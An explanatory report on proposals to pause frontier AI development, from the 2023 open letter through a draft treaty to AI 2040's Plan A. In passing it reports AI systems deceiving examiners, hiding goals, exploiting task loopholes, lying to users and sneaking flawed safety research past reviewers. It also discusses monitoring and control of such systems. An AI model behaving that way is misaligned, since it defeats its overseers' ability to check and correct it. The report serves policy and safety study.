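# What a pause in frontier AI development would be for, and the coordination it would need

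## What a pause would stop, and the kinds that have been proposed

A pause in frontier AI development is a temporary stop to building AI systems more capable than the strongest existing ones. "Frontier" refers to the strongest general-purpose systems and the work of surpassing them. Under most proposals, people could keep using existing systems, and most other AI research would continue. A moratorium is a pause that companies or governments adopt as a formal rule. Campaigners and researchers have proposed both since 2023, and in 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began discussing the subject too.

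### How developers build frontier models, and why they race

A frontier model begins with a training run. A developer gathers a very large body of text, code and images, and many thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts that material well. Engineers call this stage pre-training. They then train the model further to follow instructions, work through problems and operate software. Compute means the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Other things being equal, more compute gives a more capable model.

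Researchers also find better training methods, and this algorithmic progress means that a given level of capability needs fewer calculations each year. Suppose governments forbid training runs above C calculations while researchers double the efficiency of their methods every year. After two years, a run just under the limit achieves what would have taken nearly 4C at the start. A cap on training runs therefore slows progress without stopping it, unless governments lower the cap as methods improve or restrict the research as well. If factories keep making chips while nobody trains larger models, compute piles up, and capability may jump when the pause ends. Writers on the subject call this stockpile an overhang.

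Companies race because customers, investors and researchers tend to go to whoever has the best model. A company that stops alone takes on all the disadvantages of stopping, while the risk from its competitors' models stays the same. Each company may therefore have reason to continue even if it would prefer that everyone slow down. Governments are in a similar position with one another. In September 2026, President Donald Trump refused to slow down, saying the United States was "leading China by a lot" and intended to stay ahead (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press).

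Alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, can easily fall behind in such a race. Researchers learn most from experiments on advanced models, and they cannot study a new system's failures until someone has built it. Capability is also easier to measure than alignment, because it shows up in test scores and sales, while a system that behaves well in a test may still behave badly elsewhere. AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, which leaves people less time to find faults. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, Axios, 2026) describes months of calls for slower development, amid concern that the gap between what models can do and how well people can control them is widening.

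### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest model, eight days earlier. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training more powerful models for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

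Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared, independently audited safety protocols. These would have to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers establish a dedicated AI regulator, tracking of large pools of compute, watermarks for synthetic content, liability rules, and public funding for safety research.

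In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the work on governance would certainly take longer than six months. Its "central hope" was that competing companies would use the pause to coordinate on a safer way forward. It suspected that the companies would welcome a pause but felt pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. The institute suggested a limit on the computation in a training run to decide which systems counted as more powerful than GPT-4. As a precedent, it cited the biologists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and wrote rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference under which the research could proceed. Those biologists, however, did not face a commercial race of comparable size.

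The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures. In its first report on the letter, Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. No leading developer announced a pause in response, no government imposed the moratorium, and the six months ran out in September 2023. Every frontier model of 2026 is much more powerful than GPT-4, so a pause proposed now would need a different threshold.

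### Scott Alexander's four kinds of pause

In autumn 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity with many supporters who worry about AI, hosted a written debate on pausing. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was. *Pause For Thought*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2023), sorts their positions into four kinds of pause and a fifth position, no pause.

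| Kind | What stops | When it starts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Training of models above a set power | At once | A fixed term, such as six months |
| Surgical pause | The same training | Just before AI becomes dangerous | Slightly less than the lead over the nearest rival |
| Regulatory pause | New frontier models | At once | Until a regulator is ready, which then decides model by model |
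| Total stop | All frontier training, even for tests under a regulator | At once | As long as governments can enforce it |

The open letter called for the simple pause, and the organisers of the debate could find nobody to defend it. Alexander thought the letter was a compromise that people had signed to support something else. Most people assumed that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway, so the pause might stop nothing. If it did stop something, chips would keep improving in the meantime, and developers would make up the missing progress in one leap instead of finding faults in a series of slightly stronger systems. The laboratories that care most about safety would also be the most likely to comply, and so to fall behind. The objection about preparation time is weaker now, because OpenAI halted training that was already under way in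 2026, but the other objections do not depend on when a pause happens.

In a surgical pause, the leading developer holds off pausing until a pause would be most useful. Alexander's example has the West on the verge of dangerous AI and China two years behind. The West can then pause for just under two years and still finish first. A developer with a lead of L months that pauses for p months resumes with a lead of L − p, provided that its rival neither speeds up nor steals its work. A single leading laboratory could do this without any agreement, though an agreement could let it pause for longer. Nobody knows L with any precision, or how close dangerous AI is, and Alexander concedes that the idea is more a plea to be strategic than a worked-out plan. The more recent proposal *AI 2040: Plan A* also ties a pause to a chosen level of capability.

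David Manheim, a participant in the debate, defended a regulatory pause. He wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would readily approve small systems and test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or spreading copies of themselves. Alexander expects any such agency to refuse too much, but thinks this may be acceptable if the alternative is catastrophe. He cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he says has prevented major accidents in the United States since 1975 by blocking new plants. However, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and dozens of reactors already planned or under construction opened after 1975. Still, regulators of dangerous technologies often err on the side of delay.

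A regulator can't help if an AI system can deceive its examiners or do harm while being tested. People who expect this favour a total stop. Rob Bensinger defended one in the debate, and a later draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research organisation, would halt development until safety has been shown. Alexander doubts that a stop could last beyond a few decades, because countries outside the agreement would continue development, and better algorithms and chips would eventually make frontier training possible on a laptop. An online forecasting tool that put the technological singularity, the point of runaway AI progress, at 2040 still put it no later than 2070 when he severely restricted the world's compute. He also thinks that forgoing AI is dangerous. He put the chance that a world without AI ends in ruin or steep decline within a century at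 more than 50 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for the chance that AI destroys the world.

Manheim concluded from the debate that the participants differed mainly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values. Those who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause. Nora Belrose, for instance, took the good behaviour of language models as a sign of progress. Steven Byrnes and others answered that a system with hidden goals would behave just as well while people had power over it. Neither side persuaded the other, and much of the argument over pausing still depends on whether good behaviour is evidence of alignment.

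### Pacing and permanent bans

Pacing means slowing the growth of capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Unlike a pause, it still allows the next, stronger model to arrive, but later. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gave the idea its current name in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects a pause outright as "both infeasible and undesirable".

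A permanent ban has no end, while a pause ends on a set date or when developers meet an exit condition, a test that the parties fix in advance. Some proposals are hard to classify as one or the other. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025 and which has 134,015 signatures, calls for a prohibition on AI that far exceeds the best human experts in almost every field. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely and strong public support for building it. In form this is a pause with two exit conditions, and it applies to one class of future system, not to the next training run. It would amount to a permanent ban if the conditions were never met.

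### What the time could be for

Supporters of a pause want the time for different purposes, which require different kinds of pause. The most familiar purpose is technical safety research. A single laboratory can do this research alone, and it goes best with advanced models to experiment on, which is a reason to pause late. Amodei believes a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two for this work, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

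Making rules and building institutions depends more on legislators, inspectors and budgets than on access to the newest model. A government can take years to set up an agency, so people who want time for this work have reason to start a pause early, even if it does little for alignment research.

Public deliberation is slower still. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked whether people should automate away all jobs, or develop minds that might replace them, and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Experiments cannot settle these questions, and they would remain even if AI systems were perfectly aligned. The demand for public support in the Statement on Superintelligence also concerns this kind of deliberation.

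The institute's central hope in 2023 was agreement between rivals. Unlike the other purposes, this one must be partly achieved before a joint pause can begin, because the parties have to settle who must stop, what counts as stopping, and how each can check the others. Some of the benefit may therefore come from arranging the pause rather than from the months that follow. A company that pauses alone can use the time for safety research, but it doesn't gain an agreement with its rivals.

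### Where things stand in December 2026

One leading company has paused, another has delayed its next model, and neither Washington nor Beijing has imposed a moratorium. OpenAI halted development in July 2026, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources to safety. OpenAI halted training again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January, though no security incident had prompted the delay, as Lotz reports. Each company acted alone, whereas the 2023 letter called for a joint, verifiable pause. At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive,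 Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in September to share information on AI dangers, as Condon reports, but Trump planned no slowdown. Discussion of a pause has nonetheless spread from open letters to the companies and Washington, where calls for new restrictions are growing. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay. On 6 December Amodei opposed any pause by the United States alone and, as AsiaOne reports, called the chance of China joining a global one "very low", adding "but we should try".

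## Stopping until safety has been shown

Some supporters of a pause want governments to halt frontier development now and let it resume only when developers can show that stronger systems will be safe. The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would postpone superintelligence for as long as safety work takes, potentially for decades.

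The draft treaty is meant to put the Statement on Superintelligence into practice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed that statement, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a well-known AI textbook, said that it did not call for "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". A newer declaration, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the statement's central demand almost word for word. Neither text explains how governments would enforce a prohibition, but the draft treaty tries to.

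### Why the halt has no end date

Nobody can tell from a model's internal numbers why it made a particular choice, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and that models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. They argue that if companies cannot fix these comparatively easy problems, they are unlikely to solve the harder ones before somebody builds a superintelligence. The hardest problems may also appear only in systems so powerful that humanity could not recover from a mistake, which would rule out learning by trial and error.

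Nobody knows how long the work would take, so any fixed term would be a guess. Scher's group accepts that a five-year pause might be substantially less risky than the present race, but it might also be too short. Governments that had prepared for a long halt could end it early if research went well. If they had prepared for a short one and needed more time, they would have to negotiate an extension just as every developer was getting ready to resume. The group adds that unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power would probably occupy governments for years even if alignment proved easy.

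A short pause might be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. The draft concedes that this could work if developers became much more cautious, but still calls it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". The first systems able to help might be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need either to trust these systems or to get honest work out of them without trusting them.

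*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. The case for a halt does not require certainty of disaster, however. The draft treaty treats a 10 per cent chance as reason enough, because societies take strict precautions against nuclear accidents and other risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey it cites, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10 per cent or more, so most put it lower. The argument would still apply at 1 per cent, which is far more than nuclear regulators accept. But it supports a halt only if the halt would reduce the danger, and that depends on whether it would hold.

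### Why it must start now and cover every country

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. If only cautious developers paused, they would therefore delay superintelligence a little and leave others to build it.

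They also reject continuing development until AI is nearly dangerous and then stopping. Developers have no reliable way to predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so they may train past the danger point without knowing it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how people use it as well as how companies train its successors, which requires more intrusive inspection. Chips also spread in the meantime, and governments that come to see the military value of AI may build secret data centres.

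### Two governments in charge

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first Executive Council, where every initiative would need the agreement of both. A technical body would oversee the detailed rules, and either government could veto its decisions. The authors chose this arrangement because the two countries host most frontier development, and because a small council can change the rules faster than a large one. They expect nearly all other states to join, either to gain security and access to AI infrastructure or because of sanctions. Countries that stayed out could not own or operate chips capable of contributing to superintelligence. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, coalition members could escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the project.

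Under the double veto, either government could later block the lower caps that better training methods would make necessary. The treaty would then weaken every year, even if no one violated it.

### The caps on training

The draft measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Developers could train a new model with up to 10²² FLOP without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need approval, inspectors would monitor the run, and they could use only techniques from an approved list. Above 10²⁴, the coalition would forbid training. A lower cap of 10²³ would apply to further training of finished models, including every model that existed before the treaty. Without this cap, a company could keep improving its strongest existing model.

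These caps are below the compute used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit for a new model. Existing models could stay in service, so the most capable systems available just after the treaty took effect would be ones that companies had already built. Scher and colleagues chose low caps because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they describe the numbers as guesses that need further study.

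The coalition would treat any unauthorised training beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended, which matters because the same training run could be used for a harmless product or as a step towards a much stronger model.

### The restrictions on research

Algorithmic progress would soon weaken the caps. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need so few chips that controls on data centres would not cover it.

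The coalition would therefore restrict research into better methods for building frontier models, along with research that would make the treaty harder to verify. The authors call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no alternative. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protections. Work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars, would continue.

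It is uncertain how narrow such a ban could be. A technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one, and the authors expect the restrictions to be "somewhat broad within AI". They also admit that their definition of AI may be too wide and needs refining to clearly exclude programs such as spellcheckers.

### Gathering the chips

The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and require owners to keep every large group of chips in monitored facilities. A group would count as large if its computing power exceeded that of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

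The limit of sixteen H100s follows from the cap on training. Together, these chips can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at the draft's reference precision. At full speed they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and in practice they would probably need longer, because chips often run at half their peak or less. But an unmonitored group of this size could pass 10²² FLOP in about a week, so the limit does much more to prevent training runs above the upper threshold than above the lower one.

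Scher and colleagues argue against monitoring only new chips, which some planners favor because new chips will soon outnumber old ones. They say the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. They also distrust voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

At the monitored sites, companies could keep running existing models for their customers. Inspectors would check that nobody was secretly using the chips to train new ones. They would need continuous physical access at first, though tamper-resistant controls built into the chips might later reduce that need.

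### What the plan would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that the world would forgo the benefits of more capable AI and that industry and financial markets would lose money. The United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections might expose secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers.

They reply to the last objection that the present course is more likely to end in authoritarian rule. They say that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it, with little public oversight. But they also think companies are not on track to succeed at alignment, which this scenario requires. Anyone who shares their pessimism has to justify the new powers mainly by the risk of extinction. People who expect alignment to succeed have more reason to fear control by a small group, but less reason to accept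 a halt of several decades.

Delay has probably made a pause harder to enforce since the draft appeared in November 2025. The authors judged that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, and they wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research. They warned that if a system could do much of that research, its use would have to be controlled, which their plan does not emphasise. Since AI already does some AI research, a treaty signed in 2026 might need those controls from the start.

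### Two broader calls for a halt

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty signed by every member state of the United Nations. The treaty would set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to approve large training runs and the release of new models. Developers could not train general-purpose AI more powerful than GPT-4 unless they could guarantee its safety. The group's threshold is 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 10²⁵ FLOP, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. Systems for a single task, such as spotting cancer in medical images, would be exempt.

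PauseAI accepts that alignment may be impossible, in which case it would never allow the training. It wants strong democratic control over even a safe superintelligence, which it thinks would be too powerful for one company or country to control. It also urges individual countries, above all the United States, to pause now, though it concedes that none will hold back for long if its rivals continue. Scher's group shares this worry but focuses on the joint agreement. For the longer term, PauseAI suggests limits on publishing new training methods and on improving chips, in case people can one day train a superintelligence at home.

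A different part of civil society issued a joint statement on 29 September 2026 calling for a global moratorium. More than 60 organisations and experts backed it, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The signatories work on subjects such as digital rights, labour and the environment. They include a Nigerian press-freedom group and other members of IFEX, an international network for freedom of expression, according to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The signatories mention the warnings of extinction but give more space to harms they already see, including mass fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs.

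The signatories want governments to impose a global moratorium immediately and to begin negotiating a binding agreement. They ask companies to stop developing, deploying and selling frontier AI, and investors to suspend financing. The moratorium would end once five conditions held:

- Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, and the models have working containment and shutdown mechanisms.
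- Companies disclose their spending on safety, serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies must prevent human rights and environmental harm, with civil and criminal liability for firms and executives.
- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including runaway recursive self-improvement.
- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

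Most of these are laws and procedures that a determined government could introduce within a few years, even if alignment remained unsolved. The ban on uncontrollable capabilities would continue after the moratorium ended, so much of the work that worries Scher and colleagues might stay illegal anyway. In another respect the statement is stricter than their draft, because its demand to stop deployment and sale, read literally, would take existing frontier models off the market.

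| | Scher and colleagues | PauseAI | Joint statement of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The United States and China first, then nearly all states | Every UN member state | All governments, with companies and investors |
| Where the line lies | 10²⁴ FLOP for new models, plus research limits | GPT-4's level, or 10²⁵ FLOP | Potential for severe or widespread harm, with no figure |
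| Existing frontier models | Stay in use | No explicit recall | Sale and deployment stop |
| When work resumes | When it is no longer catastrophically dangerous | When developers can guarantee safety, under democratic control | When five conditions hold |

The statement gives no technical threshold, so governments would still have to decide which models it covers. PauseAI's threshold is easier to apply but dated, because a developer can now match GPT-4 with far less computation than OpenAI used. The third part of PauseAI's test, expected ability, covers such models if regulators can predict a model's abilities before anyone trains it.

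### Whether a halt would last long enough

An open-ended halt has to survive elections, cheating and technical progress for longer than anyone can forecast. If it collapsed before researchers had solved alignment, development would resume with an overhang, perhaps led by whoever had cheated most successfully. Scott Alexander doubts, for similar reasons, that a stop could last more than a few decades.

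A halt could fail within years if AI methods kept improving. If dangerous AI would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, and methods improved threefold each year, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough after a little over six years. A small hidden group of chips could supply that amount in a few years. If restrictions on research held improvement to 30 per cent a year, the requirement would take about 26 years to fall that far. The true starting figure is unknown, but the comparison explains why Scher and colleagues insist on restricting research. Without those restrictions, the caps on training could not hold for decades.

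The treaty's drafters concede that it might fail, mainly because of countries that stay outside it or secret state projects in member countries. Leaders might have to choose between letting a hidden project finish first and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The drafters regard a single superintelligence built outside their treaty as comparable to a mass nuclear war, so matching the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record would not be enough.

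They respond with stricter obligations, under which members would have to help stop development elsewhere, or at least not obstruct those who tried. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly forbids its nuclear-armed members from passing on weapons or helping others acquire them. The authors also considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, because a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others ample time to intervene. They decided against it because people would lose the AI they already use and governments would be less likely to sign. Instead they rely on inspection and the will to enforce the rules, and are "optimistic" that these would stop a rogue state.

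That optimism is best supported while AI still needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. It is much less well supported if a new method works on ordinary computers, and the authors acknowledge that their plan might not survive that. The effort could still be worthwhile if the plan collapsed early, since they think even five years could lower the risk substantially. But those years would help only if researchers used them well and the overhang did not cancel the gain. The authors would introduce the treaty in stages, because in 2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign it.

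## Pausing at a chosen level of capability

A five-year pause would achieve more if researchers had expert-level AI systems to help them than if they had only today's models. Some researchers therefore want developers to keep increasing capability under supervision and pause later, when AI is strong enough to do safety research but people can still contain it. The "surgical pause" proposed in 2023 relied on similar timing, but a single developer with a lead could carry it out alone. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the fullest version of the idea, in which governments choose the level of capability together and hold every developer to it.

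The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of a disastrous race to superintelligence, which Vice President JD Vance read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* has six authors, including Thomas Larsen, who led the project, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It is a year-by-year story, presented as a recommendation, in which the US government makes wise choices throughout while other countries behave as the authors would really expect. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than in about 2030, when it would otherwise arrive.

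### Why wait for expert-level AI

In an unrestrained race, people would have little time to work with expert-level systems before something stronger replaced them. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) forecasts that AI will automate coding in early 2030 and make AI software research five times as fast as it is today. By the end of that year, AI would outperform the top human experts and research would run 250 times as fast. Superintelligence would follow in early 2031. The period for working with expert-level systems would therefore last a few months, and Plan A would extend it to about five years.

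Kokotajlo explains in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, why a few months would not be enough. Developers would probably have to halt and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design. Safety measures may also make each training run longer, and tests may miss faults that a misaligned system is hiding. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers working alone would finish even in a decade.

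Stopping at the right level may be hard. AI abilities develop unevenly, so a system that matches the best people in its weakest field will surpass them in its strongest, which might be hacking or persuasion. Scher and colleagues reject late pauses partly because developers can't predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Plan A approaches the level gradually, which makes a large overshoot less likely, but regulators would still need reliable ways to measure what each new system can do.

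### From a deal in 2029 to a restart in 2040

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the president proposes a joint end to the race. China accepts. The two governments don't trust each other, so in the first year they rely on measures that are crude but easy to check. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other until each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute. All new training stops while they settle the permanent terms. Companies keep running existing models, and devices in the data centres confirm that nobody is training new ones. By the end of the year, most other countries have joined, in a body called the Consortium.

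Under Plan A, training resumes in 2030 with a ceiling on capability. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing of the plan, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek build the models. The United States and China raise the ceiling together, at the same rate. Regulators judge new systems by safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to build and use.

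In the scenario, AI equals or surpasses the top human experts in every field in 2035, and the governments stop raising the limit on its capabilities. Alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust the systems in 2039, and in 2040 regulators loosen the rules so that careful progress toward superintelligence can begin. The pause ends only when researchers have very high confidence in alignment. If they don't have it by 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely, according to 80,000 Hours.

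Plan A therefore includes two halts, one in 2029 to give governments time to negotiate and install monitoring, and another in 2035 to give researchers time to work on alignment with expert-level help.

Life would still change quickly. Economic output grows by about 50 per cent in 2032, and the employment rate falls from 52 per cent in 2033 to 17 per cent in 2038, while fees on compute and robots pay for a dividend to every American adult. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, seriously doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50 per cent growth in a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies that slower growth would not change the recommendations much. That seems right for the pause itself, although slower growth would leave governments with less to offer people who were losing their jobs.

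The political assumptions matter more. In the scenario, China agrees because its leaders fear social disruption and rogue AI, and because a country losing a race gains from an enforced tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most attractive to Beijing would be the least acceptable to Washington, since they give Chinese firms access to frontier algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Mowshowitz concedes that terms acceptable to both may be hard to find, but points out that many agreements looked impossible until governments signed them. That is a good reason to prepare terms in advance, but weak evidence that both governments would accept the ones in the scenario.

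### Total research transparency

Companies would have to publish almost everything about how they build frontier models, including their designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Outsiders could also see what research data centres were doing, while customers' use of the models would stay private. The proposal recommends against releasing the finished models, because a covert project could build on them.

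Rival laboratories and independent researchers could then spot dangerous methods and raise the alarm. A company or government would find it much harder to build a secret loyalty to itself into a model that millions of people depend on. Dozens of companies in many countries would also catch up with the leaders, so no single project would be far ahead. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the plan, calls this openness the plan's "beating heart", because governments would decide what to regulate by looking at one another's research, discussing whatever worried them and perhaps agreeing to ban it.

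This is nearly the opposite of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which restricts research into better training methods. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that open research would eventually reveal a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted only researchers with security clearances to see advanced work. The reply was that limiting what researchers may discuss would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Another participant noted that if only the American and Chinese governments knew such a method, each could use it in secret.

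The Consortium would also slow research on methods and let progress come mainly from larger data centres. It could forbid developers to use a published method, but Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that a defector could use every forbidden method at once. Openness works best while dangerous AI needs large data centres that inspectors can find. If a few hidden chips were enough, the case for secrecy would be much stronger.

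### Destroying data centres if the deal fails

Plan A keeps adding chips, so a collapse of the deal would release a very large overhang of computing power. The scenario's figures imply that the world total rises more than 200-fold, from the equivalent of about 280 million H100 chips when tracking begins to 60 billion in 2034. Plan A therefore proposes that governments be able to destroy the data centres built under the deal. It favours progress through hardware for the same reason, since a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a published algorithm.

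They call the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, after the Cold War doctrine that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would perish. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips before the Americans could take them. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. Kokotajlo also suggests kill switches that the rival controls.

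Neither country could then expect to keep its new chips after breaking the agreement, and neither would need to attack the other's territory to remove them. But the scheme would have to work quickly and on both sides at once, during a crisis between two nuclear powers. It would also leave published methods and trained models intact, so it would not fully restore the situation before the deal.

### What the AI systems would do during the pause

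AI systems would do most of the alignment research after 2035. Researchers would first study the systems' internal workings, improve the training data and redesign the training until expert-level systems were honest and cooperative, even if nobody could guarantee this in every situation. Vast numbers of those systems would then look for designs that people could understand thoroughly or even prove safe. Other copies would cure diseases, advise governments and do most office work. Meanwhile, people would debate which values the systems should have and how far the systems should obey governments.

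Kokotajlo imagines a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed, and finds it plausible that they could solve alignment in a few years. In one year they would do 100 billion human researcher-years of thinking. But many steps in research depend on earlier ones, and adding researchers does little to speed up such a sequence. Their speed would give them the equivalent of 500 years of consecutive thought in five years, minus the time they spent waiting for experiments. Supporters of a shutdown add that the skills AI is acquiring may not be the ones alignment research lacks.

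Alexander gives two reasons to accept help from systems that may be misaligned. The first is that misalignment may worsen gradually as systems act more independently, scheme more coherently and meet situations unlike their training, and expert-level systems would be only partway through that process. The second is the main safety argument and does not depend on the first. The systems would work in closely guarded data centres, where people and other developers' AI systems would monitor them.

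The hardest step is getting honest research out of the first systems. A misaligned system could submit work with a flaw that its reviewers miss, and Kokotajlo's warning about hidden faults applies here too. People can check a mathematical proof or repeat an experiment, but it is much harder to check an argument that a safety method will still work on a far more capable system. The plan needs that kind of result before 2040.

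Mitchell Porter, a commenter on Mowshowitz's survey, thinks that people would lose control much earlier, because no political order could contain a million systems of the highest intelligence. According to a reply that drew on the team's modelling, illegal projects would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and the chance that one would reach expert-level AI undetected before 2040 is around 10 per cent. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a secret superintelligence, but it deals less with the legal systems, whose influence would grow as people came to depend on them.

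The handover in 2040 drew criticism even from people who had helped with the scenario. AI systems would take final control of some powers of the state, and people could no longer shut all the systems down. In Alexander's example, an aligned system controls the nuclear missiles and refuses an unprovoked launch, while human leaders still make everyday policy. Richard Ngo, whom the project paid to criticise its drafts, wants a far slower handover, because most people could not understand and consent to one so soon after alignment became a science. Mowshowitz says the authors would also prefer a slower one. *Plan A by AI 2040*, an independent review, notes that they seem careful not to call the decision wise. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, one author agreed that AI systems may not become competent enough in philosophy by default, and wished the team had thought about this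 more carefully.

### Plan A or an indefinite shutdown

The authors also describe a Plan S, for shutdown, an indefinite halt on much the same terms as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The authors think Plan S might be better than Plan A, but they prefer Plan A, mainly because they expect any deal to break down eventually.

Alexander compares the deal with arms control agreements such as the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades until the last one expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear agreement, which lasted barely two years. Hidden chips are another reason to hurry, since the team calculates that a covert project would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. His 2023 objections to a total stop also apply, because dangerous training would keep getting cheaper and a world without advanced AI would face other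 disasters.

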